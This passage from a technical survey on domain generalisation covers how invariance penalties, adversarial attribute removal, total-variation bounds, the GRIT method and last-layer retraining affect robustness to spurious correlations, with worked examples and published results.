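The theorem proves that this φ exists but does not show that training would produce it. Spheres around the training means are an odd shape for a network to learn. Rosenfeld and colleagues note that the pooled head has lower risk outside the balls, so for large enough d_e an optimiser with unlimited data would often select their φ over the truly invariant one. But that gain applies only to a fraction p of the data, and an improvement of order 10⁻¹⁴ is far too small to influence ordinary training.

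A freshly fitted head might also avoid the problem. The last d_e features are zero in practically every training example, so a head that starts from zero, or has a norm penalty, would give them no weight. But this depends on how φ arranges its output. Suppose φ instead outputs a single number, which is the stable evidence inside the balls and the sum of the stable and unstable evidence outside them. Any head fitted on the training data would rely on this number, and would therefore rely on the unstable features in the new domain.

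A network seems unlikely to learn the exact construction, but less contrived versions are easy to imagine. An encoder for retinal photographs might learn to correct for brightness over the range that occurs in the training clinics and behave arbitrarily in a much darker room. The training objective barely constrains φ there, so its behaviour depends on the architecture and the optimiser. The theorem shows that a near-zero penalty on the training data, of any of these types, cannot establish that φ will stay invariant elsewhere. A developer also needs either a restriction on φ, as in the linear theorems, or training domains that cover the relevant conditions. Rosenfeld and colleagues add that with full coverage, one could expect pooled training to do just as well.

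### When the domain classifier is too weak

Both failures so far would remain even if invariance were measured perfectly on the training data. In practice, developers who use domain-adversarial training often rely on a much cruder measure, the accuracy of the adversary that φ was trained against. When the adversary fails to predict the domain, they may conclude that φ contains no information about it.

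In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) tested this conclusion on Twitter messages. They trained an encoder to predict either the sentiment of a message or whether it mentioned another user, while an adversary tried to predict the author's race (using dialect as a proxy), gender or age. All the labels were balanced, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy. After training, they froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, the attacker, on its output.

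In the sentiment task, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0% after 50 passes through the data. The attacker reached 56.0% with the same architecture and data, and 59.7% on messages not used in the adversarial training. The table gives the attacker's accuracy (%) for all four combinations. The adversary's accuracy was close to 50% in each.

| Main task | Attribute | Without adversarial training | After adversarial training |
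|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5 | 56.0 |
| Mention | Race | 71.5 | 63.1 |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1 | 58.5 |
| Mention | Age | 59.4 | 57.3 |

Adversarial training removed more than half of the recoverable information about race in the sentiment task, but very little of the information about gender. Elazar and Goldberg then tried larger adversaries, heavier penalties and several adversaries at once. Five adversaries lowered the accuracy of recovering race in the sentiment task to 54.8%, but with ten the model could not learn the main task. No setting worked best in every case, and none removed all the recoverable information. They conclude that the adversary's score during training "cannot be trusted".

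Removing the attribute was harder when it helped to predict the label, which is the case that matters most for domain shift. Elazar and Goldberg made one dialect account for 80% of the messages with one sentiment and 20% of those with the other. With the standard adversary, the attacker reached 60.6% accuracy on balanced data. With larger adversaries, attacker accuracy rose to between 63.8% and 69.4%.

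During training, an adversary has to keep up with an encoder that is being updated against it, whereas an attacker can be trained for longer on a frozen encoder. This may be why a simple attacker can succeed where a larger adversary failed. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (Paul, Ferrari and colleagues, 2026) trained a network to predict the age of mice from gene activity in several datasets. Its adversary had several layers and received five updates in every training step. The adversary's loss rose and levelled off, as expected when the encoder is succeeding, but a logistic regression could still recover a considerable amount about the dataset and other attributes. Stronger adversarial training mostly reduced how much it could recover, though not steadily.

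The attacker can also be too weak. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) describe a representation on which their neural-network attackers did no better than chance, while a support vector machine with a flexible kernel reached about 80%. When they compressed the representation to fewer dimensions, the neural networks matched the support vector machine, so the networks had previously failed to learn information that was present.

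For this reason, Akbari and colleagues report the best result from ten attackers (three neural networks and seven support vector machines). By this standard, the best earlier removal method still left the attribute recoverable from a fine-tuned BERT at 12 to 14 points above chance on three datasets, two of which use the same Twitter corpus as Elazar and Goldberg. Akbari and colleagues' method, which directly minimises a measure of non-linear dependence, reduced recovery to chance level, and deeper networks and random forests did not recover more. So thorough removal seems possible, at least against the attackers they tried.

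Removing this information can, however, make the predictor less accurate. With a balanced sample of Twitter messages, reducing the recovery of race to 55% lowered sentiment accuracy only from 75.4% to 74.5%. With an 80/20 imbalance, it lowered sentiment accuracy from 72.4% to 57.8%. Akbari and colleagues attribute this larger loss to the skewed sample, which gives a biased estimate of the dependence. Some loss is unavoidable when the attribute is correlated with the label, for the same reason given earlier about hiding the domain. Hospital images may pose a similar difficulty. De Jong and colleagues doubt that anyone can fully remove information about the medical centre from a finished pathology encoder, because the directions that encode it probably overlap with those that encode biology.

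### How much harm the remaining information can do

Domain information that can be recovered from the representation does no harm if the prediction head doesn't use it. *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (2026) demonstrates this by appending the domain label to the frozen features of an image classifier and preventing the existing head from using it. The domain becomes perfectly recoverable, but no class prediction changes. The two-stage pipeline, however, fits a new head, and nothing constrains that head to leave the domain information unused.

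The average recovery rate also doesn't show how the information about s is distributed across inputs. Suppose φ keeps c and an attacker can recover s with 56% accuracy. If φ contains a noisy copy of s that has a 56% chance of being correct on every input, the copy matches y only 55% of the time in the pooled training data. The head gives the copy a weight of about 0.19, compared with 1.39 for c, so the head's predictions still follow c and deployment accuracy stays at 0.8.

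φ could instead reveal s exactly for 12% of inputs and not at all for the rest. The attacker's accuracy is again 0.12 + 0.88 × 0.5 = 56%. On those 12%, the head predicts from s and is right only 10% of the time in deployment, which lowers overall accuracy to about 0.72. If such inputs make up 60% of the new domain, accuracy falls to 0.38. Elazar and Goldberg found some evidence of uneven leakage. The messages for which attackers consistently identified the author's race contained rarer words. These words may have received too few updates during training for the adversary to remove their associations.

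### Violations in training and violations in the new domain

To predict whether a head will transfer, a developer needs to know the violation between the training data and the new domain. Every measurement so far is of the violation among the training domains, which can differ greatly from it. The table compares the two violations, both conditional on the label. The last column uses the pooled training data, and the entries for the construction by Rosenfeld and colleagues use the numbers given earlier.

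| Representation | Measure | Between training domains | Between training data and new domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| (c, 0.01·s) | Gap between average features | 0.002 | 0.016 |
| (c, 0.01·s) | Total variation distance | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Invariant on balls only | Total variation distance | At most 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | More than 0.999 |

Better attackers and scale-free measures improve the third column but cannot supply the fourth. Unlabelled inputs from the new domain can supply part of it. They would show the violation in the construction with balls, because features that were always zero in training would no longer be zero. They would show no violation if φ kept only s, because s has the same distribution in every domain. Any guarantee for a nearly invariant representation must therefore assume a limit on the violation in the new domain, including the part that can be detected only with labels.

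## Bounds on the loss caused by imperfect invariance

Total variation distance bounds the loss caused by imperfect invariance, because it bounds how much any head's risk can change between domains. The gap between average features does not bound this loss, because shrinking an unstable feature reduces the gap, but a head can scale the feature back up.

### The basic bound

Suppose that losses lie between 0 and M, and that the joint distributions of (φ(X), Y) in domains a and b differ by at most ε in total variation. The risk of any head then differs by at most Mε between the two domains. If w_a is the best head in a and w_b the best in b,

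R_b(w_a∘φ) ≤ R_a(w_a∘φ) + Mε ≤ R_a(w_b∘φ) + Mε ≤ R_b(w_b∘φ) + 2Mε

The middle step holds because no head has lower risk than w_a in domain a. The excess risk of w_a in b is therefore at most 2Mε. For the error rate, M = 1, so if ε = 0.05, the error rate of w_a in b is at most 10 percentage points higher than that of the best head for b.

This bound can't be improved in general. Let φ be constant, and suppose that 50% of patients are ill in a and 45% in b. A head that always predicts illness is one of the best in a. In b it is wrong 55% of the time, while a head that always predicts health is wrong 45% of the time. The distance is 0.05 and the excess is 0.10.

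Log loss has no upper limit, so the developer has to restrict the head's probabilities. With a range of 0.01 to 0.99, the maximum loss M is about 4.6 and the bound for ε = 0.05 is 0.46. This bound is nearly useless, since predicting 50% every time gives a loss of only 0.69.

A developer can estimate the distance between two training domains with a domain classifier. *Representation via Representations* (Deng, Ding and colleagues, 2020) shows that the best classifier's success rates in the two domains add up to 1 plus the total variation distance between the two feature distributions. A distance of 0.05 corresponds to an average accuracy of 52.5%. To include the label in the distance, the classifier also needs the label as an input. But the ε in the bound is the distance to the new domain, which nobody can measure without data from that domain.

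Deng and colleagues replace it with an assumption about how domains arise. They suppose that nature draws domains at random, and that every possible domain lies within a distance δ of one that has probability at least p. Apart from sampling error, the error rate in any new domain is then at most

(2/p)·(average training error) + δ

If p = 0.1 and the training error is 2%, the bound is 40% plus δ. Both p and δ describe domains the developer may never have seen. The bound also applies to every predictor in the class, so it is no tighter for invariant ones. As stated, it seems to need a further assumption, because δ compares only the inputs. A rare domain with familiar inputs and reversed labels would have δ = 0 but an error rate near 100%.

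### Allowing the features to become more or less common

The basic bound also counts harmless changes, such as one clinic having older patients when φ includes age.

We can avoid this by applying the argument separately at each feature value z. Suppose P(Y | φ = z) differs by at most ε between domains a and b for every z. Then the best output at z in domain a has an excess risk of at most 2Mε at z in domain b. The average excess risk over all z is therefore also at most 2Mε, however P(φ) changes. This version requires a head that can choose its output freely at each z, and training data that contain every z found in the new domain.

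Squared loss gives a better bound. The best output is the mean of Y given φ = z, and the excess risk in b is the average squared difference between the two domains' means. If these differ by at most 0.05 everywhere, the excess is at most 0.0025. *Chaos Is a LADDER* (2026) proves a similar result for classifiers with log loss. Under its assumptions, an error in the representation changes the head's parameters in proportion to its size, but the target's excess risk only in proportion to its square. A separate term for how well the source domains cover the target remains even if the representation is perfect.

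Estimating this ε requires labels from the new domain, so authors usually assume a value. *Causally-Aware Information Bottleneck for Domain Adaptation* (Javidian, 2026) assumes ε = 0 for a known set of variables, chosen so that the remaining variables add no information about the label. In a simulation where many of the remaining variables reversed their relation to the label, a predictor restricted to this set had a root-mean-square error of 1.02 in the new domain, compared with 10.03 for a predictor that compressed all the variables.

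Unlabelled inputs from the new domain are not enough to bound this loss. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) splits the mismatch between domains into a mismatch in the features and a mismatch in the label given the input. It aligns only the features, on the grounds that the second mismatch is often small. That mismatch is large in the two-feature example, where the relation between s and the label reverses.

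### Why an average over training data is weaker

No developer can check P(Y | φ = z) at every z, so in practice they measure an average. Let v(z) be the total variation distance between P_train(Y | z) and P_new(Y | z), and let B be the largest value of P_new(z)/P_train(z). Then

Σ_z P_new(z)·v(z) ≤ B·Σ_z P_train(z)·v(z)

and the excess risk in the new domain is at most 2MB times the average violation over the training inputs.

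Suppose φ is faulty on 1% of training inputs, and such inputs make up 60% of a new domain, a ratio of 60. If the fault makes the head wrong on every input it affects, it accounts for 1 percentage point of the error rate in training and 60 in the new domain. In the construction by Rosenfeld and colleagues, which hides the unstable features only near the training data, the ratio is more than 30 trillion.

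The developer can in principle estimate B using only unlabelled inputs from the new domain, but the largest ratio tends to come from the feature values that are rarest in training, where the estimate is least reliable. Without inputs from the new domain, the developer can only assume a limit on B.

### GRIT: removing directions estimated from pairs

Bai, Currie and colleagues (2025), in *GRIT*, which they revised in October 2026, use a different kind of evidence. Someone supplies pairs of inputs that a predictor should treat alike, such as the same bird photographed against land and against water. The method works on frozen features:

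1. For each of k pairs, compute the difference between the two feature vectors, δⱼ = φ(xⱼ) − φ(xⱼ′).
2. Find the r directions in which these differences are largest, which are the leading eigenvectors of (1/k) Σⱼ δⱼδⱼᵀ.
3. Project those directions out of every feature vector.
4. Fit a head on what remains, and choose r with validation data.

In the two-feature example, if a pair differs only in s, its difference vector lies along s. GRIT removes this direction completely, even for φ = (c, 0.01·s), so none of s is left for a head to amplify. Noise in the pairs makes the direction harder to remove. If s shrinks by a factor of 100 and the noise stays the same, the ratio of noise variance to signal variance grows by a factor of 10,000.

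The main assumption is that the feature space contains a linear subspace S for which P(Y | z_S) is the same in every domain, where z_S is the projection of the features onto S. The distribution of z_S may change between domains, and so may everything about U, the directions perpendicular to S.

For a linear head w and log loss, Bai and colleagues prove that

R_new(w) ≤ R_train(w) + C(w) + ρ·‖w_U‖

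Here w_U is the part of w that lies in the unstable directions, and ρ is an upper bound on the root-mean-square shift of the features in any of those directions. The proof uses a hypothetical "bridge" domain, where z_S and Y are distributed as in training but the unstable features behave as they do in the new domain. Going from training to the bridge changes only the unstable features. Log loss never changes by more than the head's score does, so this step raises the risk by at most ρ·‖w_U‖. Going from the bridge to the new domain changes only how common each value of z_S is, and C(w) is the resulting change in risk.

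To bound ‖w_U‖, they assume that each observed difference is a clean difference within U plus independent noise, with mean zero and variance σ² in every direction. Let r* be the true number of unstable directions. If r is at least r*, then with probability at least 1 − η the risk of the fitted head in the new domain is at most the sum of

- the training risk of the best head that uses only S, which remains even with perfect pairs;
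- C(w), the effect of changes in how common the stable features are;
- a cost for removing too many directions, which is zero if r = r* or if the best stable head gives the extra directions no weight;
- an estimation term, K·[(√x + x)·√(h/k) + x·h/k], where x = σ²/g and h = d + ln(1/η).

In the estimation term, d is the number of features and g is the mean squared clean difference in the weakest unstable direction. K grows with ρ and with the size of the features and of the head's weights. When there are already many pairs, halving this term takes four times as many pairs. Because g depends on the direction the pairs cover worst, a thousand pairs that vary only the brightness don't help with camera wear. The theorem assumes unlimited labelled training data.

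Removing too few directions is much worse than removing too many. If the head still uses an unstable direction, its error rate can approach 100% in a new domain that satisfies the assumption.

Bai and colleagues tested the theory on handwritten digits with two colour cues. Each cue matched the label 95% of the time in training and reversed afterwards. They built the 96 features so that the two unstable directions were known. The table shows the bracketed expression in the estimation term for η = 0.05 next to their measurements. This expression excludes K, whose numerical constant the theorem does not specify.

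| Pairs | Bracket | Measured error in the unstable directions | Accuracy after reversal, GRIT | Accuracy after reversal, consistency penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| 256 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 75.9% | 71.6% |
| 4,096 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 80.0% | 71.4% |

Removing the true directions would have given 80.3%. When the pairs left out one of the two cues, accuracy fell to 0.02%.

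The consistency penalty in the last column uses the same pairs, but adds λ times the average squared difference between the head's scores for the two members of a pair. Noise in the pairs makes it penalise stable directions as well. Bai and colleagues prove a bound for this penalty. Even with the λ that minimises the bound, a term of σρ‖w*‖/(2√(g + σ²)) remains however many pairs there are, where w* is the best stable head. This fits the plateau near 71%, although a wider search might have helped, because the best λ was the largest they tried in nine of ten runs with 4,096 pairs.

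### Results on ColoredMNIST, Waterbirds and UrbanCars

For the main comparison, Bai and colleagues fitted linear heads on frozen CLIP features under eight training objectives. Their ColoredMNIST data had 256 pairs showing the same digit in both colours. Colour disagreed with the label 10% and 20% of the time in the two training domains and 90% of the time in the test domain. A quarter of the labels were wrong, so a classifier that read every digit correctly would score 75%. For Waterbirds, they made 240 pairs showing the same bird on land and on water, and scored each head on the combination of bird and background where it did worst.

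The table shows some of the results as percentage accuracy. Risk distribution matching makes the losses in the worst domain resemble those in the pool, and GroupDRO minimises the loss of the worst group.

| Data | Objective | Alone | With consistency penalty | With GRIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ColoredMNIST | Pooled training | 17.0 | 57.2 | 67.9 |
| ColoredMNIST | IRM | 59.9 | 61.3 | 70.3 |
| Waterbirds | Pooled training | 52.7 | 66.8 | 70.1 |
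| Waterbirds | IRM | 47.8 | 77.9 | 78.8 |
| Waterbirds | Risk distribution matching | 52.8 | 78.6 | 76.3 |
| Waterbirds | GroupDRO | 79.8 | 81.7 | 81.9 |

GRIT improved all 16 combinations of objective and dataset, and beat the consistency penalty in all but one, risk distribution matching on Waterbirds. With GroupDRO on Waterbirds, it beat the penalty by only 0.25 points (95% interval −0.44 to 0.95). All methods had help from the validation data, which included a third colour setting for ColoredMNIST and group labels for Waterbirds.

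UrbanCars tests whether pairs must cover every shortcut. The task is to distinguish urban from country cars, and the background and a nearby object each match the label in 95% of training images. Bai and colleagues divided 256 pairs between the two shortcuts. The last two columns give worst-group accuracy when settings were chosen by performance on the worst validation group, and when they were chosen by average performance with the validation groups weighted as in training.

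| Pairs varying background / object | Background mismatched | Object mismatched | Worst group | Worst group, training-weighted choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training, no pairs | 45.4 | 76.0 | 20.4 | 15.3 |
| 256 / 0 | 88.5 | 68.4 | 56.7 | 49.3 |
| 128 / 128 | 79.1 | 85.1 | 71.9 | 51.7 |
| 0 / 256 | 53.9 | 94.1 | 43.8 | 44.0 |

Mixing the pairs scored 15 points higher than the best single type under one rule, but only 2 points higher under the other. Much of the benefit therefore depended on validation examples in which the shortcuts failed.

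A developer could estimate σ and g from the pairs if r is chosen correctly and the noise is as assumed. But C(w) and ρ depend on the new domain, and K contains an unspecified constant. Bai and colleagues accept that their bounds "explain dependencies rather than certify individual experimental runs". The linear subspace is also only an approximation for CLIP. On UrbanCars, accounting for 90% of the variation took 151 of the 512 directions for backgrounds and 166 for objects, and the leading directions overlapped strongly.

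*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Zaazou and Thomas, 2026) provides some independent support for near-linearity. Zaazou and Thomas pasted objects onto backgrounds and compared the features of each composite with the sum of the features of its parts. The average cosine similarity was 0.82 for a CLIP encoder and 0.91 for a similar encoder, SigLIP 2, compared with 0.66 to 0.75 for encoders trained without text. They then trained encoders to give an object the same features on any background, froze them and fitted linear heads. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds exceeded 90% even when every training bird appeared on its usual background.

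One of their ablations shows that an invariance check on artificial data can be misleading. They replaced the target features derived from each object with one arbitrary vector per class. Worst-group accuracy was still 90.2% on synthetic composites, but only 11.7% on real photographs.

### Removing only some of the shortcuts

On UrbanCars, pairs that varied only the background made the head worse when the object was mismatched. Alavi (2026) explains this in *Peel, Don't Whack* with a model in which the evidence from each feature adds up, as in the two-feature example.

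Suppose the stable feature is right 90% of the time, the background matches the label 95% of the time in training, and a watermark matches it 80%. Their weights in the log-odds are 2.20, 2.94 and 1.39. The table gives the total evidence for the true label when the stable feature is right, so a negative number means a wrong prediction.

| Removed | Background misleads | Watermark misleads | Both mislead |
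|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.64 | 3.76 | −2.13 |
| Watermark | −0.75 | 5.14 | −0.75 |
| Background | 3.58 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Both | 2.20 | 2.20 | 2.20 |

Removing only the watermark makes the predictions wrong for images with a misleading background, because the watermark had helped to outweigh the background. The worst case still improves, and Alavi proves that in this model it never gets worse as a developer removes more shortcuts. The developer only needs to remove enough of them that the stable feature outweighs the rest combined, as it does here once the background is gone.

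Results on bird photographs with two shortcuts, the background and a watermark, followed this pattern. Removing the background's influence raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, but lowered accuracy on images where only the watermark was misleading from 97.3% to 93.5%. Removing the influence of both shortcuts raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%.

Alavi's method trains on edited images, such as a bird moved to a new background, and an automatic validator decides which edits to accept. Some accepted edits damage the bird itself while keeping its label. In the model, the share of such edits that training can tolerate is

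(p − q)/(2p − 1)

where p is the accuracy of the stable feature and q is the probability that corresponds to the combined log-odds of the remaining shortcuts. In the example, training tolerates 12.5% bad edits if the watermark remains (q = 0.8) and 50% if no shortcut does (q = 0.5). Real networks were more fragile. With only the background covered, 5% bad edits lowered worst-group accuracy on the bird photographs from 93.4% to 63.4%. Alavi had predicted a tolerance of 10%, and got 3% after correcting for the unequal numbers of the two kinds of bird.

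Checks for remaining shortcuts can also fail. In an image task with eight redundant shortcuts, changing any one of them rarely changed the prediction, because the others outweighed it. A test that counted changed predictions detected no shortcuts in three of five runs, while a test that measured changes in the head's score detected all eight.

Alavi also derives a bound in which a developer can estimate every term without the new domain. A predictor can be wrong on a valid edited input only if it was wrong on the original or the edit changed its prediction. Apart from allowances for sampling, this gives

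error on edited data ≤ error on ordinary data + max_t Γ_t/(1 − b_t)

where Γ_t is how often accepted edits of type t change the prediction, and b_t is an upper limit on the share of bad edits among them, which comes from a human or other reliable audit. If ordinary error is 2%, accepted edits change 3% of predictions and at most 5% of them are bad, the bound is about 5.2%. It held in all 20 tests on the bird photographs, but was loose, at 7.8% to 8.9% against measured errors of 1.6% to 1.8%.

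The bound covers only a narrow family of new domains, those that are mixtures of ordinary data and single valid edits. It also assumes that the validator does not favour some inputs over others. It does not cover shortcuts that nobody thought to edit, or domains where a known shortcut reverses.

### When the shift has a limited size

If the shift in the unstable features is bounded, removing them usually discards useful information. Suppose a developer in the two-feature example assumes that s will match y at least 60% of the time in any new domain. The predictor with the lowest worst-case log loss gives s a weight of ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41, compared with ln 4 ≈ 1.39 for c. Its loss is 0.49 in the worst permitted domain and 0.40 in the first training domain, while the head on c alone has a loss of 0.50 in both. If the assumption is false and s matches y only 10% of the time, the predictor's loss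 rises to 0.62.

Sola, Bühlmann and Shen (2025), in *Causality-Inspired Robustness for Nonlinear Models via Representation Learning*, prove a guarantee of this type for a numerical label. They assume that some non-linear function of the inputs gives features that are related linearly to one another and to the label, and that each domain adds its own random shift. An autoencoder learns these features up to a linear change of coordinates and a constant. With R₀ as the squared error in an unshifted reference domain and ωₑ as weights that sum to 1, the linear head then minimises

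R₀ + γ·Σₑ ωₑ(Rₑ − R₀)

after centring the data on the reference domain. Setting γ = 0 uses only the reference domain and γ = 1 is pooled training. Larger values penalise heads whose error rises in the shifted domains.

Sola and colleagues show that this expression equals the worst-case squared error over all shifts up to γ times as strong, in mean square, as the weighted average of the training shifts. No other predictor, linear or not, has a lower worst-case error if the noise and shifts have elliptical distributions (such as Gaussians) and the shifts change the average label only through the features.

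Suppose the head predicts Y, which has mean 0 and variance 1, from a single unstable feature Z = Y + noise + shift. The noise has variance 1, and the shift is independent of Y and the noise. If the mean squared shift is at most τ, the best coefficient on Z is 1/(2 + τ).

| Limit τ | Best coefficient | Its worst-case error | Worst-case error of the unshifted domain's head | Error if the head ignores Z |
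|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 2.50 | 1 |

For every finite τ, using Z partially gives a lower error than ignoring it. But if a developer plans for τ = 2 and the shift is 8, the error is 1.13, which is worse than ignoring Z.

The training domains determine the directions and relative sizes of the shifts, but not γ. If the reference domain and one domain with a mean squared shift of 1 have equal weight, protection up to τ = 2 requires γ = 4, and nothing in the training data shows whether that is enough. No γ protects against shifts in a direction that never varied between the training domains.

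In simulations, this method had lower errors in shifted domains than both pooled training and IRM. Sola and colleagues suggest that IRM may have done worse than pooled training because it guards against unlimited shifts, while the simulated shifts were limited. They also predicted the activity of one gene from that of nine others in human cells, and tested on cells in which experimenters had suppressed genes outside the ten. Their method was generally more accurate than the other two, especially at larger γ, and its performance levelled off once γ exceeded about 10.

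## Fitting the head when unstable features remain in the representation

Many developers start from a representation that was not trained to be invariant. Ordinary training and self-supervised training (which learns from inputs without labels) usually produce an encoder with both stable and unstable features. Fitting the head by pooled training would then reproduce the pooled predictor, so developers who want robustness have to fit the head differently. They can change its training data, the weight of each example or the scale of the features.

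### Refitting the last layer on balanced data

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, showed how much the choice of data can achieve. Their method works as follows:

1. Train a network on all the training data in the ordinary way.
2. Discard its last layer and freeze the rest.
3. Take held-out examples with a record of both the label and the unstable attribute, and subsample them so that every combination of the two (a "group") is equally common.
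4. Fit a logistic regression on the frozen features, with a penalty that sets many weights to zero.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for ten random balanced samples and average the weights.

Balancing, like the reweighting by Makar and colleagues, removes the association between the label and the unstable attribute, so in the two-feature example a head fitted on (c, s) ignores s. A head fitted on (c, 0.01·s) also ignores s, because s no longer helps predict the label and the head gains nothing by giving it a large weight.

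The table gives accuracy in percent. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and only 1% of the training photographs show blond men. In MultiNLI, the task is to classify how two sentences are related, and the unstable feature is the presence of negation words. In CivilComments, the task is to classify whether a comment is toxic, and the unstable feature is the mention of a demographic group. The averages weight each group by its frequency in training.

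| Data | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, last layer refitted | Worst group, GroupDRO | Average, ordinary training | Average, last layer refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 91.4 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 88.9 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 77.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 69.9 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

Refitting one layer did about as well as GroupDRO, even though GroupDRO trains the whole network and needs group labels for all the training data. Giving up features that help on data like the training data lowers the averages.

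These results suggest that the original networks had learned the stable features but gave them too little weight. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by replacing the backgrounds of the Waterbirds test images with plain grey. Worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%, and from 38.4% to 94% for a network trained without any birds on the wrong background. These networks were pretrained on ImageNet, so some of the bird features may come from pretraining. But the same pattern appeared in networks without pretraining, on images made by stacking an easy picture on top of a harder one. When the easy picture predicted the label perfectly in training, worst-group accuracy was 0%, yet a logistic regression on the frozen features could usually still identify what the harder picture showed, though it did much worse when that picture was of a car or truck.

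### Why refitting helps

*Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) reported that refitting can greatly improve worst-group accuracy while using group labels only to choose settings. If this were generally true, developers could skip the most expensive step.

Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, looked for the reason. They suspected that ordinary training squeezes the features of each class towards a single point, an effect called neural collapse, and that the common groups determine where that point lies. Features of held-out examples would not have collapsed, so a new head fitted to them might learn the widest-margin boundary between the classes, which might ignore the unstable feature.

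The evidence went against this. Their measure of collapse did not approach zero on any of the four datasets above, even after more than three times the usual training. The refitted heads had not reached the widest-margin solution even after ten times the usual number of steps. A group's margin also had little relation to its test accuracy, with correlations between −0.14 and 0.53.

Hill and colleagues then varied the ratio of rare to common examples from 0.05 to 1, separately for the network and the head, while keeping the amount of data fixed. Refitting gave significant gains only when the head's data were better balanced than the network's. On the standard datasets, refitting without balancing never clearly beat ordinary training.

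This also explains some of the earlier successes without group labels. On Waterbirds, for example, the head's data came from a validation set that was already better balanced than the training set. *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues, 2023) instead gives more weight to held-out examples that the original network predicts poorly. The weight is proportional to exp(−γp), adjusted for class frequency, where p is the probability the network assigned to the correct label. Examples from rare groups tend to have low p, so this partly balances the groups.

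However, weighting by errors gives more weight to unlucky cases as well as to examples with misleading backgrounds. If we apply these weights to the pooled predictor in the two-feature example, γ ≈ 3.3 makes s match y in half the weighted data. A head fitted on these data ignores s and is right 80% of the time, but it gives its answers a probability of only 61%, because the weights are also higher for examples in which c is wrong. A clinic that used the probabilities would need to recalibrate them.

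### How much weight rare examples need

Subsampling discards data, so a developer might prefer to keep every example and weight the rare ones more heavily. The usual weight is the ratio of the common class's frequency to the rare class's, which is 4 if the rare class makes up 20% of the data. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025) show in *Thumb on the Scale* that this weight is too small when the head has many features relative to its number of examples.

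They model the features of each class as Gaussian with the same spherical noise, and fit a linear head by squared loss. Let π₊ and π₋ be the frequencies of the rare and common classes, and let δ be the number of features divided by the number of examples. As both numbers grow with δ fixed, the weight that equalises the two classes' error rates is

ρ = π₋/π₊ + (π₋/π₊ − 1)·δ/(2π₊ − δ) = (2π₋ − δ)/(2π₊ − δ)

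provided that δ < 2π₊. With π₊ = 0.2 and five examples per feature, δ = 0.2 and the weight is 7 instead of 4. With fewer than 2.5 examples per feature, no weight equalises the errors. This weight also minimises the worst class's error if raising the weight always helps the rare class and hurts the common one, as it did in their simulations.

Their formulas also show how much subsampling can increase error. If the class means are 4 standard deviations apart and π₊ and δ are both 0.2, the error rate in each class is 5.5% with the optimal weight and 9.1% after subsampling. With perfect knowledge of the classes, it would be 2.3%.

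Real features are far from spherical, so Stromberg and colleagues count only the directions that account for 99% of the variance. A CelebA task about straight hair had three such directions. With 20 examples, the formula gives a weight of about 5.3 instead of 3.8, and the larger weight gave a much lower worst-class error. With 1,000 examples, the two weights are nearly equal, but neither was the best in practice. The analysis covers imbalance between classes, not groups, so it is only a rough guide for removing a shortcut.

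### When the frozen features are not good enough

No choice of weights can recover a stable feature that the network has mixed inseparably with an unstable one. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2022), in *Freeze then Train*, analyse when this happens in a two-layer linear network with unlimited data. The label is a stable signal u plus noise of variance a. In training, an unstable feature z equals the label plus noise of variance b, but in deployment z is only noise. Ordinary training combines them as

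α·u + (1 − α)·z, where α = b/(a + b)

Suppose u has variance 1 and the network passes only this combination to the head. The head can rescale it but can't separate u from z. If a = 0.25 and b = 1, then α = 0.8, and the refitted head has a squared error of 0.31 in deployment, close to the optimum of 0.25. If a = 1 and b = 0.25, then α = 0.2 and the error is 1.80, which is closer to the error of 2 from ignoring the input than to the optimum of 1.

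Ye and colleagues prove that, when a is smaller than b, the error after long training is at most (1 + a/b) times the optimal error. When a is larger, some excess error remains no matter how long training continues. They point out that Waterbirds is an easy case because the bird always determines the label, while the background is wrong 5% of the time.

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tried the method on photographs of skin lesions. In training, 46% of the benign lesions and none of the malignant ones had a coloured patch beside them. Refitting the head raised accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch from 64.4% to 85.8%, but lowered it on benign lesions without a patch from 94.3% to 77.7%. Worst-group accuracy therefore rose by 13 points, and benign lesions without a patch became the worst group.

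Activation maps suggested that some neurons responded to the lesion in images without a patch and to the patch in images with one. A new last layer can only keep or drop such a neuron. Le and colleagues caution that activation maps may be inaccurate. To balance their data, they pasted patches into malignant images, so a head could have learned to recognise the pasting. This might be why it did better on both groups with patches than on either group without.

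Earlier layers may also contain stable features that the last layer lacks. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) therefore selects features from all layers before fitting the head, and reports significant gains in worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

### Why regularised heads prefer high-variance features

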